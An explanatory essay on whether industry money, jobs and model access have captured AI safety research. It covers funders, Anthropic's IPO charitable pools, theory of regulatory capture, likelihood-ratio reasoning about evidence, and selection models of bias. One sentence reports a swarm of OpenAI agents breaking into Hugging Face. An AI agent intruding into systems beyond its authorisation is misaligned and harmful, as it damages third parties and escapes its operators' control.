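# Observable signatures of industry capture in AI safety research

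## Who pays for, trains and employs AI safety researchers

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. The harms range from fraud and bad medical advice to a system that its own developers can no longer control. Universities, government institutes and nonprofits employ some of these researchers. Others work for frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them study their employer's products. The labs also decide which outsiders may examine a model before its release. The field's largest private donors were early investors in Anthropic.

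Some critics suspect industry capture, a lasting shift in what a research field studies or concludes towards an industry's interests, caused by that industry's money, jobs, access or status. The labs' defenders answer that safety work has to happen where the models are. The suspicion has grown in 2026 because the field is about to receive a great deal of new money whose value depends on the price of lab shares.

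### The lines of research

Alignment training researchers change how a model learns so that it does what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers. Evaluators test how a model behaves and what it can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. Theorists use mathematics and philosophical argument to work out what a highly capable system would tend to do and whether people could still correct it. Governance researchers study the laws, company policies and treaties that might keep AI development safe. Other researchers study harms that arise when AI is used, such as discrimination, fraud or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

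Some AI safety research depends on a lab's cooperation far more than the rest. Theorists can work without access to a lab's models, and governance researchers mostly read documents. Interpretability research requires a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and the leading labs keep the weights of their strongest models private. Outsiders can study models whose weights anyone may download, but a finding about a weaker model may not hold for a stronger one. People who study the harms that arise when models are used often want records of real conversations, which the companies hold.

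### Jobs, grants, access and fellowships

A lab affects research most directly by paying salaries. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it went public in November 2026. Only some of them are safety researchers. Employees also own shares, which will make many of them millionaires. The company recruits among people who already worry about AI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, were on the list for a February 2026 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and took up AI risk early. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab together had fewer than half as many people on the list.

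Labs give outside safety researchers little in direct grants compared with what philanthropists spend. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI back the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023 with help from philanthropic partners. The fund has just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and one recent round drew more than 100 proposals. Anthropic spends far more on neighbouring subjects. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market and $150 million for Claude Corps, which places early-career workers in nonprofits to help the organisations use AI. Anthropic also gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Of these three sums, only the labour-market money pays for research, and that research is at the edge of AI safety.

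Model access and computing power are harder to price, because a lab can grant or withdraw either without a payment that would show up in anyone's accounts. The value of access became clear after July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that one was Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Outsiders could hardly have done that analysis without OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI chose who did it.

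Fellowships are paid, fixed-term programmes that bring newcomers into safety research under a mentor. Labs can influence them by providing mentors, running their own programmes, as Anthropic does, and hiring graduates. Philanthropists fund many of the fellowships that labs don't run.

### Coefficient Giving

The nonprofits that do safety research outside the labs depend heavily on one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A donor guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai safety funder bulletin*, ranks it the biggest funder in AI safety "by far". It began as a way to give away Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and most of its money still comes from Good Ventures, the foundation he runs with his wife, Cari Tuna.

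Coefficient's spending reached a record of over $1 billion in 2025, according to its chief executive, Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Smith reported in September that it was on track for $2 billion in 2026. Both totals include global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Coefficient's staff expected to move around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI alone in 2026, according to their recruitment post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. If both forecasts hold, about half of Coefficient's giving this year will go to AI.

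A small staff directs these sums. According to the recruitment post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Besides choosing among applications, grantmakers there identify gaps in the field, recruit people to found organisations that would fill them, and then fund those organisations. One reader of the post said that five groups could each use another $10 million, including METR, which evaluates frontier models, and MATS, a fellowship programme. Another replied that Coefficient had already funded almost all of them.

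Redwood is an example of how much a single donor can matter. Coefficient helped it get started and in November 2025 gave it $36 million, more than three times the labs' joint fund. When Smith asked whether safety infrastructure like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger said it "clearly would not". Berger said governments also have safety institutes, but these have struggled to keep staff.

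AI safety also has other donors. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy people on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people from the field for a month or two at a time to distribute millions of dollars. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its AI resilience programme. In October 2025, according to Transformer, Coefficient conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money in AI safety and called for more funders to correct its blind spots.

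Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

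If that nonprofit is Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Coefficient's AI grants also holds a large stake whose value depends on Anthropic's share price, which is a closer tie than if another nonprofit holds it. Tax records do not settle the question, because the latest return in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer. Good Ventures paid out $377 million to charity that year and had $7.94 billion in assets at the end of it.

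### Anthropic's listing and the money that follows it

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger discussed this estimate in the interview with Smith and said that if the new donors spend a tenth of their assets each year, that would be "$40-ish billion", or four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending.

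That figure covers every cause the donors might choose, from malaria nets to animal welfare, so it is not a budget for AI safety, though people sometimes quote it as one. It also assumes that both companies go public and that donors spend quickly. Coefficient estimates in its recruitment post that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years. Even that would be far more than the field receives now.

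Anthropic met its part of the condition in November, when it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading began on November 19. The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Several pools of charitable money now consist of Anthropic shares. The table gives their value at the $83 listing price. Canelakes took the size of the company's fund from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator before listing. The amounts for employees are based on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, which used a price of $95.

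| Pool | Value at $83 a share | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (846.8 million shares, 5% of the company) | about $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has announced no timetable for payments |
| Shares that employees have pledged | about $20 billion | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Shares that Anthropic adds to match employees' pledges | about $46 billion | Three for one for longer-serving staff, one for one for newer staff |
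| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | about $112 billion | Not legally binding; sales restricted for up to 365 days |

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching scheme. The co-founders' total of $112 billion is based on the prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that each of the seven holds about 240 million shares, and the total is 80% of those holdings at $83 a share. This is the largest amount in the table and the least certain, because Anthropic described the pledges in the prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

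All four amounts move with the share price. Each $1 change in the price changes the combined value of the three pools other than the co-founders' by roughly $1.6 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two sessions later, which cut the value of those three pools by more than $15 billion. If the price reaches about $124.50, which is 50% above the listing price, Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund. The price has since fallen. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on November 28 that the company's market value had slipped from $1.76 trillion at the first close to nearer $1 trillion, though part of that gap may come from different ways of counting the shares.

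Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is a reasonable forecast but goes too far as a description of the past, because most of Coefficient's money has come from Facebook shares and it made the Redwood grant a year before Anthropic listed. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so spending from the new pools cannot explain much about research published so far. The expectation of that money might, since nonprofits have known for months that it was likely to come.

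### The allegation and the labs' answer

Critics argue that researchers and charities hoping for money from lab employees will avoid work that could hurt the labs. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, described how this might happen. Groups that test models for Anthropic or propose workable rules stand to gain from employees' donations, while groups that want AI development to stop probably do not. Holly Elmore, who directs one such group, PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

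A refusal is weak evidence by itself, because Coefficient's staff say they turn down or delay good applicants when they have too few people to investigate them or better uses for the money. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but the personal ties are close. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. The revised policy requires outside reviewers of Anthropic's safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged, however, that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

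Those nonprofits have different rules about industry money. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has been even stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from lab employees when Transformer wrote about them in March.

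*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a long reply that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 to defend the company against a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei argued for a "race to the top", in which a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for its competitors, and has much more influence if its own models are among the best. As evidence of good faith, he listed choices that cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for SB 53, California's AI safety law. Calvin had pointed to other choices, such as dropping a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility but accepted that some other items on Calvin's list were mistakes.

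Some safety researchers also have a good technical reason to work at labs, because only people inside the company, or with its permission, can change how a frontier model learns or watch it while it trains. This reason applies much less to theory or governance research.

Many people with ties to the labs still criticise them openly. Moskovitz told the New York Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September over safety concerns, joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

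Mowshowitz's verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic's approach looks good if careful engineering by people who take the risks seriously can solve the problem, but if it is much harder than that, having the most conscientious company in the lead does not help enough. A researcher could honestly hold either view, though the first is more comfortable for someone whose salary or grant comes from Anthropic.

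## What industry capture of research means and what counts as evidence of it

The idea that an industry can win over the people whose job is to check it comes from the study of government regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule obtains regulation "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used that phrase in it.

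One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits tended to be lower where railways made short hauls, on which trucks competed best. They were higher where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

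In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that an industry has captured a regulator only if it has deliberately and repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They reject Stigler's method of working out a law's purpose from who gains by it, because every policy makes somebody better off. They think anyone who alleges capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, then show that policy moved away from it, that the industry intended the change, and that the industry did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

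Few cases, if any, meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. They think American airline regulation came closest, under a board that had not let in any new major airline between 1938 and Stigler's article. Even there, they find proof of the industry's role elusive. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, called their definition "exceptionally demanding".

### Influence without bribes

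Industry can influence regulators through unstated shared assumptions as well as material rewards. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls influence through such assumptions cultural capture. He studied the American agencies that loosened banking rules before the crisis of 2007 to 2009 and argued that their staff tended to identify with the banks. He also argued that regulators are more likely to accept a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status or people they know socially. In 2010, an employee of an existing bank regulator told an executive at a large financial institution, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the employee for one of the visiting staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency.

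Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, draws on experiments in which people treated members of their own group better even when the experimenters had formed the groups at random. They make his account of cultural capture believable, but they do not measure how often such loyalties decide a policy, and he accepts that this will usually be impossible to prove. He writes that the hard part is telling cultural capture from plain ideology.

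Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, doubts that anyone can tell cultural capture from persuasion, because a regulator who adopts the industry's idea may simply have found it convincing. Carpenter and Moss accept that cultural capture can happen, but only where firms deliberately try to change how people think, for private gain and at the public's expense.

### A definition for research

In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014) applies the theory to his own profession. Economists often need companies' private data, and they get it more easily if they are known for treating their sources kindly. They may also hope for consulting work or a board seat. Business people make up much of their audience outside universities, so research that business people like becomes better known even if no economist sets out to please anyone. Zingales found that papers with conclusions favourable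 to managers were more likely to appear in economics journals and to attract citations. Capture would produce that result, but so would those papers being better. An AI safety researcher who wants early access to a model, or a job at a lab, is in much the same position as these economists.

Research is captured when an industry's money, jobs, access or status causes a lasting shift towards the industry's interests and away from what the field would otherwise study or conclude. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's definition, this one uses the field's own likely course as the baseline rather than the public interest, because people don't agree on which research serves the public best. It also doesn't require intent, since most of the pressures that Zingales describes work without a plan. Leaving out intent makes capture easier to allege, so a critic needs better evidence that industry ties caused the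 shift.

Capture is different from fraud, in which researchers knowingly misreport results. Every paper in a captured field could be accurate while nobody asks the questions that would trouble the industry. Capture is also narrower than influence. A lab engineer who explains to an outside researcher why her experiment would fail on a real model has influenced her work, probably for the better.

A conflict of interest creates a risk of bad judgement, even if the person who has it then judges well. Capture, by contrast, means that the field has actually shifted toward industry's interests.

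Honest agreement is hard to tell from capture because both can leave the same record. DellaVigna and Hermle (2014) faced this problem in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, a study of film reviews in newspapers and magazines whose owners also made films. A Wall Street Journal critic might praise a 20th Century Fox film because News Corp. owned both companies, or because the critic likes the kind of film Fox makes. They separated taste from favouritism by matching on reported preferences, and found no evidence of bias. This method needs a record of people's preferences that is independent of who owns the outlet, and AI safety researchers rarely leave a comparable record.

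### What AI policy experts said

The most direct evidence that industry tries to capture AI research comes from people who have observed it. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about corporate influence on American AI policy, held in January and February 2024 with experts such as congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and grantmakers. Experts in 10 of the interviews named academic capture as an important channel of influence, fewer than named agenda-setting (15) or direct advocacy such as lobbying (13).

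The experts described companies that fund university research centres, endow professorships and provide computing power that academics cannot afford. One AI ethics researcher recalled being at a conference with a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. When the researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, a large percentage said they had.

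These answers show that informed people take the channel seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about whether research has changed. Wei and colleagues showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, chose the sample partly by convenience and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They were studying policy, so by academic capture they meant influence over scholars who in turn influence lawmakers. They count influence as capture only when it leads to a policy against the public interest. Most of the experts did not think this had happened in the United States, though many worried about how much influence the companies had.

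### Captured compared with what?

Every claim of capture depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Engstrom makes this point about regulation, where people can present almost any policy as serving the public. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals.

To detect capture in AI safety research, it is better to compare the field with a world that has the same money and access to models, but where the people providing them gain nothing from the labs' success, than with a world without industry money. Without the labs there would be no frontier models to study, and without fortunes made in technology many of the nonprofits that study them would not exist. Nobody can observe the better comparison, so researchers can only use rough substitutes, such as comparing people who take a lab's money with colleagues who have no industry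 ties, or with themselves before they took it.

Researchers and funders outside industry have biases of their own. Some researchers without industry ties applied to labs and were rejected, and others stayed away because they disliked the labs. Zingales notes that economists who write for the general public may cater to its strong demand for criticism of business. Engstrom warns against comparing a flawed institution with an ideal one. Legislatures and courts, the usual alternatives to a regulator, also respond to interest groups. Governments and philanthropists also want things from the research they fund.

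Capture can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. If AI safety research is weakly captured, its findings are still worth having and the remedy might be more independent funding. If it is strongly captured, governments that rely on its findings would do better to start again with other experts.

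Three cases are difficult to classify.

If a researcher joins a lab because she already believes its approach is right, comparing her papers from before and after the move would show no change in her views. The lab may still shift the field by giving her computing power and an audience that an equally good researcher with the opposite view lacks. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies need not pay anyone to change their mind, because they can back people who already sincerely hold views that suit them. Whether this amounts to capture depends on how many such people the labs support and who loses out, so it cannot be judged from one researcher's career.

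A topic that the labs favour may also be the most important one. Detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers could be an example, since a deceptive model is both dangerous and hard to sell. If researchers would have worked on this without the labs' support, there has been no capture. If they would have neglected it, the definition applies even though the public gains. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, but it seems clearer to separate the question of what caused a shift in research from whether the shift was good. Topics on which the labs and the public want different things, such as whether a company's own safety claims are accurate, are a better test of capture.

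A critic of one lab may take money from a rival. She then has a conflict of interest, and a study that counted all criticism of labs as a sign of independence would misclassify her. Wei and colleagues similarly question the sincerity of some companies' complaints about regulatory capture because the complaints seem to serve the companies' own interests. The critic may still be right, and other researchers can check her findings.

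### Which way the bias should run

Research can serve a lab's interests by making AI look either safe or dangerous. Stigler expected industries to seek regulation, especially rules that keep out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss also describe the opposite, corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens rules or their enforcement to save itself money. Critics of AI labs could therefore make opposite predictions. Industry ties might lead researchers to play down danger, which would head off regulation, or to play it up, which would make the product sound powerful and invite rules that only a large company can afford to follow.

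Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to limit competition, and two doubted it was happening. One thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars. The other said AI developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, which was a fair point in early 2024 but is hard to defend after Anthropic's listing.

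Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), for example, accuses researchers of exaggerating. The organisation, which campaigns against online censorship, describes a cycle in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, and the resulting fear increases demand for evaluators. It presents METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator, although METR takes no money from AI companies. Much of its case consists of connections between people and organisations, which would exist even if no evaluator had exaggerated a result.

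If a low estimate of AI danger from a lab's researcher counts as protecting the company, and a high one counts as advertising it, any estimate can be explained as capture. Anyone who tests for capture therefore has to predict the direction of the bias before looking at the data, and do so for a particular company and question. For example, a company that markets itself as careful has more to gain from talk of danger than one that lets anyone download its models.

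How dangerous AI is and whether the labs can manage the danger are separate questions. Both kinds of critic could expect researchers with industry ties to have more faith in the labs' ability to manage it. Such faith is a lab-friendly prior, a starting belief that makes it easier for frontier labs to carry on, and people can hold it whether they think the danger is large or small. A survey that measured only how worried researchers were would therefore miss it.

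### Whether belief is a conflict of interest

When critics accuse a lab of buying favorable research, the lab can reply that they have their own causes to promote. A Scottish judge accepted a similar argument in 2005 in rejecting a lifelong smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco. The judge considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid experts, who had devoted their careers to the subject.

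Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that a nonfinancial interest is not in itself a conflict of interest. They use the US Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement, and they add three rules for telling a conflict from an ordinary interest. First, a person can in theory get rid of a conflict, as when a scientist sells shares, but nobody can get rid of their training. Second, a conflict pushes in a consistent direction, while a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a dispute. Third, a conflict can spread far beyond one person, as happened when tobacco companies paid for research on second-hand smoke. Some conflicts that meet the first two rules involve no money, such as having to judge a friend's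 grant application.

Bero and Grundy also think that treating beliefs as conflicts shuts people out unfairly. They cite an analysis of experts who had to step aside from US drug advisory committees because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Each case led to a decision that favoured industry, and nobody had to step aside for supporting a drug.

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) counts ideological stakes as conflicts of interest, along with financial and professional ones. In its randomised survey of economists and the American public, a conflict reduced trust in a paper's findings by 28% on average, though the effect varied widely by type of conflict. Barrios and colleagues estimate that readers value a paper with a conflict at 61% of one without. These figures measure readers' suspicions, so they don't show whether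 belief actually biases research in a predictable way.

A stronger objection to Bero and Grundy comes from how AI safety is organised. If one dominant funder prefers applicants who share its outlook, a belief can push a whole field in one direction, as a sponsor's money can. The belief would then meet two of their three rules. Even so, this would be industry capture only if the outlook served the labs and industry ties had helped to spread it. A study of capture should record researchers' beliefs separately from their funding, because a belief they already held may explain both where they work and what they conclude.

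### How much a pattern can prove

A pattern is evidence of capture only if it is more likely to appear with capture than without it. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of seeing the pattern if capture has occurred, divided by the probability of seeing it if capture has not. Multiplying the odds of capture before seeing the pattern by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

Suppose a pattern has a probability of 0.8 in a captured field and 0.6 in one free of capture. The ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.33, so observing the pattern raises the odds of capture by only a third. Someone who thought capture was 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4) should now think it is 25% likely. The table applies the same calculation to other invented figures.

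| Probability of the pattern with capture | Probability without capture | Likelihood ratio | Belief in capture afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |

A pattern that capture produces only three times in ten can still be strong evidence of capture if almost nothing else produces it. But if nearly every field shows a pattern, it is worthless as evidence, however well it fits the theory. Predicting that researchers at labs will differ from other researchers, without specifying how, has this problem. The two groups will almost always differ in some way, whether or not there is capture, so finding a difference has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

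One of the truck rules of the 1930s is much stronger evidence of capture than Stigler's correlations. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. A heavy truck damages the road wherever it is going, so the rule is hard to explain without the railways' influence. In AI safety, a grant agreement that allowed a lab to block unfavourable results would be similarly strong evidence.

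Statements of motive are often weaker evidence of capture than they seem. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president to leave the new railway commission alone, because with age it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have repeatedly quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only a prediction by someone who may have had an interest in the matter. An email in which a lab executive hoped for friendly research would have the same weakness.

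Failing to find a pattern that is more likely under capture is evidence against capture. Suppose a pattern has a probability of 0.8 if research is captured and 0.6 if it is not. The probabilities of its absence are then 0.2 and 0.4, so failing to find it halves the odds of capture. A critic who reports only the patterns that did appear will overstate the evidence for capture.

Several weak patterns can add up, but only if they are independent. Three independent patterns, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would together multiply the odds by about 2.4. In AI safety, one cause may produce all three. If better access to models leads researchers with lab ties to choose certain topics, it will also affect whom they cite and which benchmarks they use. A critic who treats the three patterns as separate evidence would then be counting the same fact three times.

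### Other causes of the same patterns

Access to models is the most common confounder, a third factor that can link industry ties to research even if the ties haven't changed anyone's judgement. Researchers with lab ties can run experiments that others cannot, so they will publish more on subjects that require a frontier model. Comparing them with outsiders who have equal access would remove this difference. But it might also hide some of the capture, because labs may give access to outsiders they expect to treat them favourably, as Zingales suspects companies do with their data. A study should therefore report the comparison both with and without adjusting for access.

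Talent sorting can also be mistaken for capture. If labs hire the most able researchers, those researchers' papers will attract more citations and their topics more followers wherever they work. People also choose employers according to their values. Kwak cites the observation that people who seek work at the US Environmental Protection Agency probably arrive with strong views about the environment. Following the same researchers before and after they join a lab controls for lasting differences in ability and outlook, but it cannot show whether the job changed their views or they took the job because their views had already changed.

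If a technique developed at an AI lab becomes popular because it catches real failures, that is scientific progress, even if the lab benefits. Researchers with no industry ties would probably adopt it too, and outsiders would be able to replicate its results. If it spreads mainly among people with lab ties, or works only in the labs' own tests, scientific progress is a less likely explanation for its popularity.

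Finally, labs may agree with the field because safety advocates shaped the labs, rather than the reverse. Anthropic recruits from people who were already worried about AI, and Karnofsky joined it from the field's largest funder. If a topic was popular with independent researchers before any lab paid for it, the labs probably followed them. But a lab that first took its ideas from outside researchers can later use its money to favour the ideas it likes best, and the topic's early popularity would then make that capture hard to see.

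## How a field can shift when nobody changes their mind

A lab can make its favourite ideas more common in a research field without persuading anyone. If researchers already disagree, it can support the ones whose work suits it. Those researchers will then publish more, train more students and move into senior posts. This is selection, in which a field's average view shifts because different people enter, stay or rise, without anyone changing their mind. Conversion is a change in one person's views or work after they take industry money or an industry job.

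Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that industry money can bias a field even if every researcher in it stays honest. They think three conditions are enough: researchers start out with different views, the field rewards merit, and industry can choose whom to fund. Both sides in arguments about industry money can miss this problem because they have mostly argued about whether the money corrupts researchers. Critics suspect that it does, perhaps without the researchers noticing, and the researchers reply, often truthfully, that it has not.

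### The heart drugs

Holman and Bruner's main case is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. According to the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, heart attack survivors with many skipped beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. It seemed to follow that suppressing the skipped beats would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs could make some patients' hearts less stable and that most patients needed no treatment. The Harvard group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether people died.

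Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed the irregular beats, which they could measure in days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more. Drug companies looking for academic partners approached researchers like them. The manufacturers held a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive", and another argued against using Lown's system for grading patients in research. Researchers with other views attended but gave no talks.

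During the early 1980s, suppressing irregular heartbeats became the usual measure of success, even among researchers who had no industry money. After Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began to study them much more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as in 1978, before he worked with industry. Researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels.

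A large randomised trial ended the consensus in 1989. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 7.7% of patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after ten months, against 3% of those taking a placebo. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that drugs of this kind killed tens, if not hundreds, of thousands of people. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial, which they would have been unlikely to do if their job had been to protect the drugs.

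The case shows that companies chose researchers for views the researchers already held. It is weaker evidence that this choice created the consensus. A measure that produces results in weeks appeals to any researcher with a small budget, so the field might have adopted it without the companies' help, though probably more slowly.

### The model, step by step

Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which funding cannot affect anyone's judgement, to answer the possible objection that the money must have influenced Morganroth in some way he did not notice. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which scientists choose between two treatments and learn from each other's results.

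In their version, 20 scientists compare a drug with no drug. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, so the drug does slight harm. The scientists don't know this, and they measure success in different ways. One might count a steadier heartbeat and another survival. For each scientist, the simulation draws a personal success rate for each treatment at random from a bell curve centred on the true rate. With a wider curve, the scientists' methods differ more, and more scientists have a method that makes the drug look better than no drug.

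Each round then runs as follows:

1. Every scientist tests whichever treatment she currently thinks is better. She runs between 50 and 100 tests, depending on how productive she is.
2. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
3. A company pays for extra tests by any scientist whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. The grant is 20 extra tests a round in some simulations and 100 in others.
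4. There is a 2% chance that one scientist, picked at random, leaves. A newcomer arrives with random beliefs and copies the method of an existing scientist. The chance of copying a particular scientist is proportional to the number of tests she runs.

Because the company's threshold is 48%, it also funds some scientists whose methods make the drug look better than it is but still worse than no treatment.

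The grant makes a funded scientist influential in two ways. If she used to run 75 tests a round, the larger grant lets her run 175, so her colleagues see far more of her data. A newcomer is also 2.3 times as likely to copy her method as the method of an unfunded colleague who runs 75 tests.

Even without a company, fewer scientists settled on the better treatment as their methods became more varied. Company money reduced the number further, and larger grants had a greater effect. When all the scientists used the same method, the company had nobody to favour, so selection did not occur.

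The scientists in the simulation do change their minds about the drug, because they learn from one another's data. Only the grant's second effect, on whom newcomers copy, is selection in the strict sense. The first works by honest persuasion, and it reaches people who never took industry money, like some of the cardiologists who adopted the companies' preferred measure. If funded researchers' papers have already influenced unfunded researchers, comparing the two groups will underestimate the effect of the money.

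A company can strengthen both effects with publicity. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that selection increases the number of results that suit an industry, and the industry can then circulate those and leave out the rest.

### A small example

Suppose 100 AI safety researchers are optimists, who think techniques developed inside labs can manage the main risks, and 100 are doubters. On average, the optimists put the chance of this at 70% and the doubters at 30%. Labs fund only the optimists. In each round, the doubters recruit just enough people to replace those who leave, while the number of optimists doubles.

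| Round | Optimists | Doubters | Optimists' share | Average estimate in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 67% | 57% |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 62% |
| 3 | 800 | 100 | 89% | 66% |

After n rounds, the optimists' share is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1). The field's average estimate has risen by 16 percentage points, although no researcher has changed their estimate and there are as many doubters as before. If the number of jobs were fixed, the same formula would give the shares, but the number of doubters would fall.

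Doubling is an extreme assumption. If funding made the optimists grow only 10% faster than the doubters, their share would be 57% after three rounds and would take 22 rounds to reach 89%. That is 11 years if each round is a six-month fellowship, and more than a century if each is a five-year doctorate. Selection can therefore change a young field with short training programmes much faster than an old field with long ones.

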